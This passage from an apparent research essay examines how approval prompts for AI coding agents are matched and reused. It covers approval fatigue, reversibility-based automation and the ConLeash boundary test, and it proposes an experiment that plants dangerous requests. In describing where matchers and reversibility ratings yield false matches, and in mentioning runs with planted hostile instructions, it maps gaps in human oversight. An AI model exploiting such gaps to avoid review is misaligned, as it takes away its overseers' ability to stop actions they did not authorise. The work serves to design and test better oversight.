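| What must match before the phone reuses an answer | Prompts per person | Answers that fit, all users | Answers that fit, people whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the app is visible | 2.0 | 81% | 52% |
| The type of data | 3.8 | 82% | 58% |
| The app and the type of data | 12.3 | 85% | 64% |
| Those two, and whether the app is visible | 15.8 | 83% | 64% |
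| The type of data, visibility and which app is in the foreground | 16.9 | 85% | 67% |

The strictest rule needed eight times as many prompts as the loosest and raised the overall fit by only about three percentage points. It helped the people who varied their answers more, but still got a third of their decisions wrong. A model that learned from each person's answers and other people's answers reached 96.8% after 12 prompts.

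Adding conditions to a match doesn't help much, then, unless people care about them. We can't tell from the study which conditions matter for agents, because an app reading a phone's location is very different from a command deleting files. The participants' answers also had no effect on their phones, and one question a day would hardly have tired anyone. But the same comparison would be easy to run on shell commands, with the working directory, the paths and the contents of scripts as the conditions.

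Learning from past answers has its own risk. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Someone who has approved 50 similar commands may have stopped reading them, so those approvals may be a poor reason to make the matcher looser.

### Looser matching for actions that can be undone

A compromise is to match loosely when a mistake is easy to undo and strictly when it isn't. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important test of how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough state before every destructive local action to undo it, while still requiring human approval for irreversible external actions. People already do something somewhat similar. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write,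 delete or gain extra privileges.

We can estimate how much looser the matcher could be. Let $p$ be the chance that a match is false, $c$ the chance that the reviewer would catch it, $h$ the time lost if the wrong action runs, and $q$ the time it takes to answer a prompt. On average, a prompt saves $p\,c\,h$, so it is worth showing only if

$$p\,c\,h > q.$$

Suppose a reviewer takes 15 seconds to answer a prompt and catches 17% of false matches. If restoring a deleted folder from a snapshot takes 10 minutes, a prompt is worthwhile only when the chance of a false match is above about 15%. Without a snapshot, someone might spend an eight-hour day rewriting the scripts in the folder, and the threshold falls to about 0.3%. The threshold for the same command is therefore 48 times higher with a snapshot.

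This works only if someone notices the damage while the snapshot still exists. A missing `build` folder will usually break something within minutes, but a missing folder of old contracts could go unnoticed for a year.

Restoring a file can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this by having someone else edit a file after the agent had changed it. Putting back the saved copy erased the other person's work, and merging the versions worked only when the edits were in different paragraphs. They count a change as fully reversible only if no outsider has seen it or acted on it. If an agent publishes a file by mistake and people read it, the change is therefore not fully reversible, even if a backup can restore the file.

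One approach sorts tool calls into five levels of reversibility, and by default its program requests approval from the middle level up. In recordings of 1,209 agent runs without an attack, the program would have requested approval 1,904 times, while a simple rule that separated reading from writing would have done so 1,895 times. So at least with these settings, considering reversibility didn't reduce the number of approval requests.

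Saving copies of files first removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs, but 14 from runs in which someone had planted hostile instructions. All 15 changes could be undone in the simulation, so the prompts may have been unnecessary. But saving copies would do little for a designer who wants fewer interruptions in everyday work.

Even the reversibility levels are open to dispute. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their own ratings with help from an AI system and still agreed with only 75. Most of the changes were to a less reversible level. If a matcher's strictness depends on such a rating, a wrong rating produces a false match.

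Other designs use reversibility but keep the person involved. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps that would undo an action and shows them before the person approves it. If there are none, the person has a good reason to stop and read. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action, so the person can cancel it then or undo it later. The agent doesn't wait for an answer, so a distracted user won't delay it but won't cancel anything either.

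### Showing what has changed

Another design prompts the person again only when an action goes beyond what they approved, and shows how it does so. ConLeash, the program described in *Options, Not Clicks*, records each approval as a boundary with four parts: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what kind of effect the call has. It then applies a containment test, letting a later call run without a prompt if the call stays within the boundary on all four parts.

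Suppose an agent wants to search for prices in a sales folder. The person can allow a search of one file, the folder or the whole project. If they choose the folder, later searches there run without a prompt. If the agent then tries to search the home directory, ConLeash prompts the person again because that search goes beyond the approved folder.

This is stricter than a permission for a whole tool and looser than an exact match. On the 50 real sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier authorisation. Auto mode stopped six, because it checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the developer authorised it. Li, Khabra and colleagues marked the 291 calls using their own definition of a boundary, which favours ConLeash, but a matcher for approvals has to make this kind of distinction.

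In a 16-person study of ConLeash, participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting choice covered the whole tool. About 42% of calls then needed no prompt. People seem willing to grant narrow permissions when the program offers them. If people allow `python *` under strict matching mainly because they have no convenient alternative, offering narrower permissions may help.

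But ConLeash relies on a language model to translate each call into the four parts. If the model translates two different calls into the same four parts, the exact comparison will match them. The study also measured only what people chose and preferred, not whether they caught more dangerous actions.

A prompt could go further and show how the new action differs from the approved one. After someone has approved `rm -rf build`, a prompt for `rm -rf build dist` could read "As approved on Tuesday, but also deletes everything in `dist`". This takes a second to read and looks different from the routine prompts that people have learned to dismiss. To write this message, the matcher needs reliable information about the effects of both actions, for instance from a trial run. If the matcher misses an effect, the short message would be worse than the full command, because the person would have less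 reason to look for anything else.

### An experiment that would settle it

A useful experiment would randomly assign developers to a strict matcher, a loose one, or one that asks only about differences. The developers would first agree that the researchers might test them at some point, then use the matcher on their own projects for several weeks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, and counts each missed error as direct evidence of weakened judgement.

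Here the researchers would plant requests for dangerous actions at random points and make sure that none could run. Each request would first go through the matcher and any rules the developer had written. The main result would be the share of all planted actions that were stopped, whether by a person or automatically. Counting only the actions that reached a prompt would leave out those let through by a loose matcher's false matches or by the broad rules that a strict matcher leads developers to write.

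To test the causal assumption, the researchers would also vary the number of harmless prompts at random within each group. If each person's result depended on one planted action, about 105 people with few prompts and 105 with many would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 17% versus 5%. Planting more actions per person would reduce the number of people needed, but participants would soon start looking for the planted actions.

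If people with fewer prompts caught three times as many planted actions, a loose matcher could be safer even with many false matches. If they caught about the same share, fatigue would no longer be a reason to loosen the matcher. The remaining reason would be that people write broad rules to avoid a strict matcher's prompts, which the researchers could check by comparing how many developers in each group had allowed `python *` by the final week.
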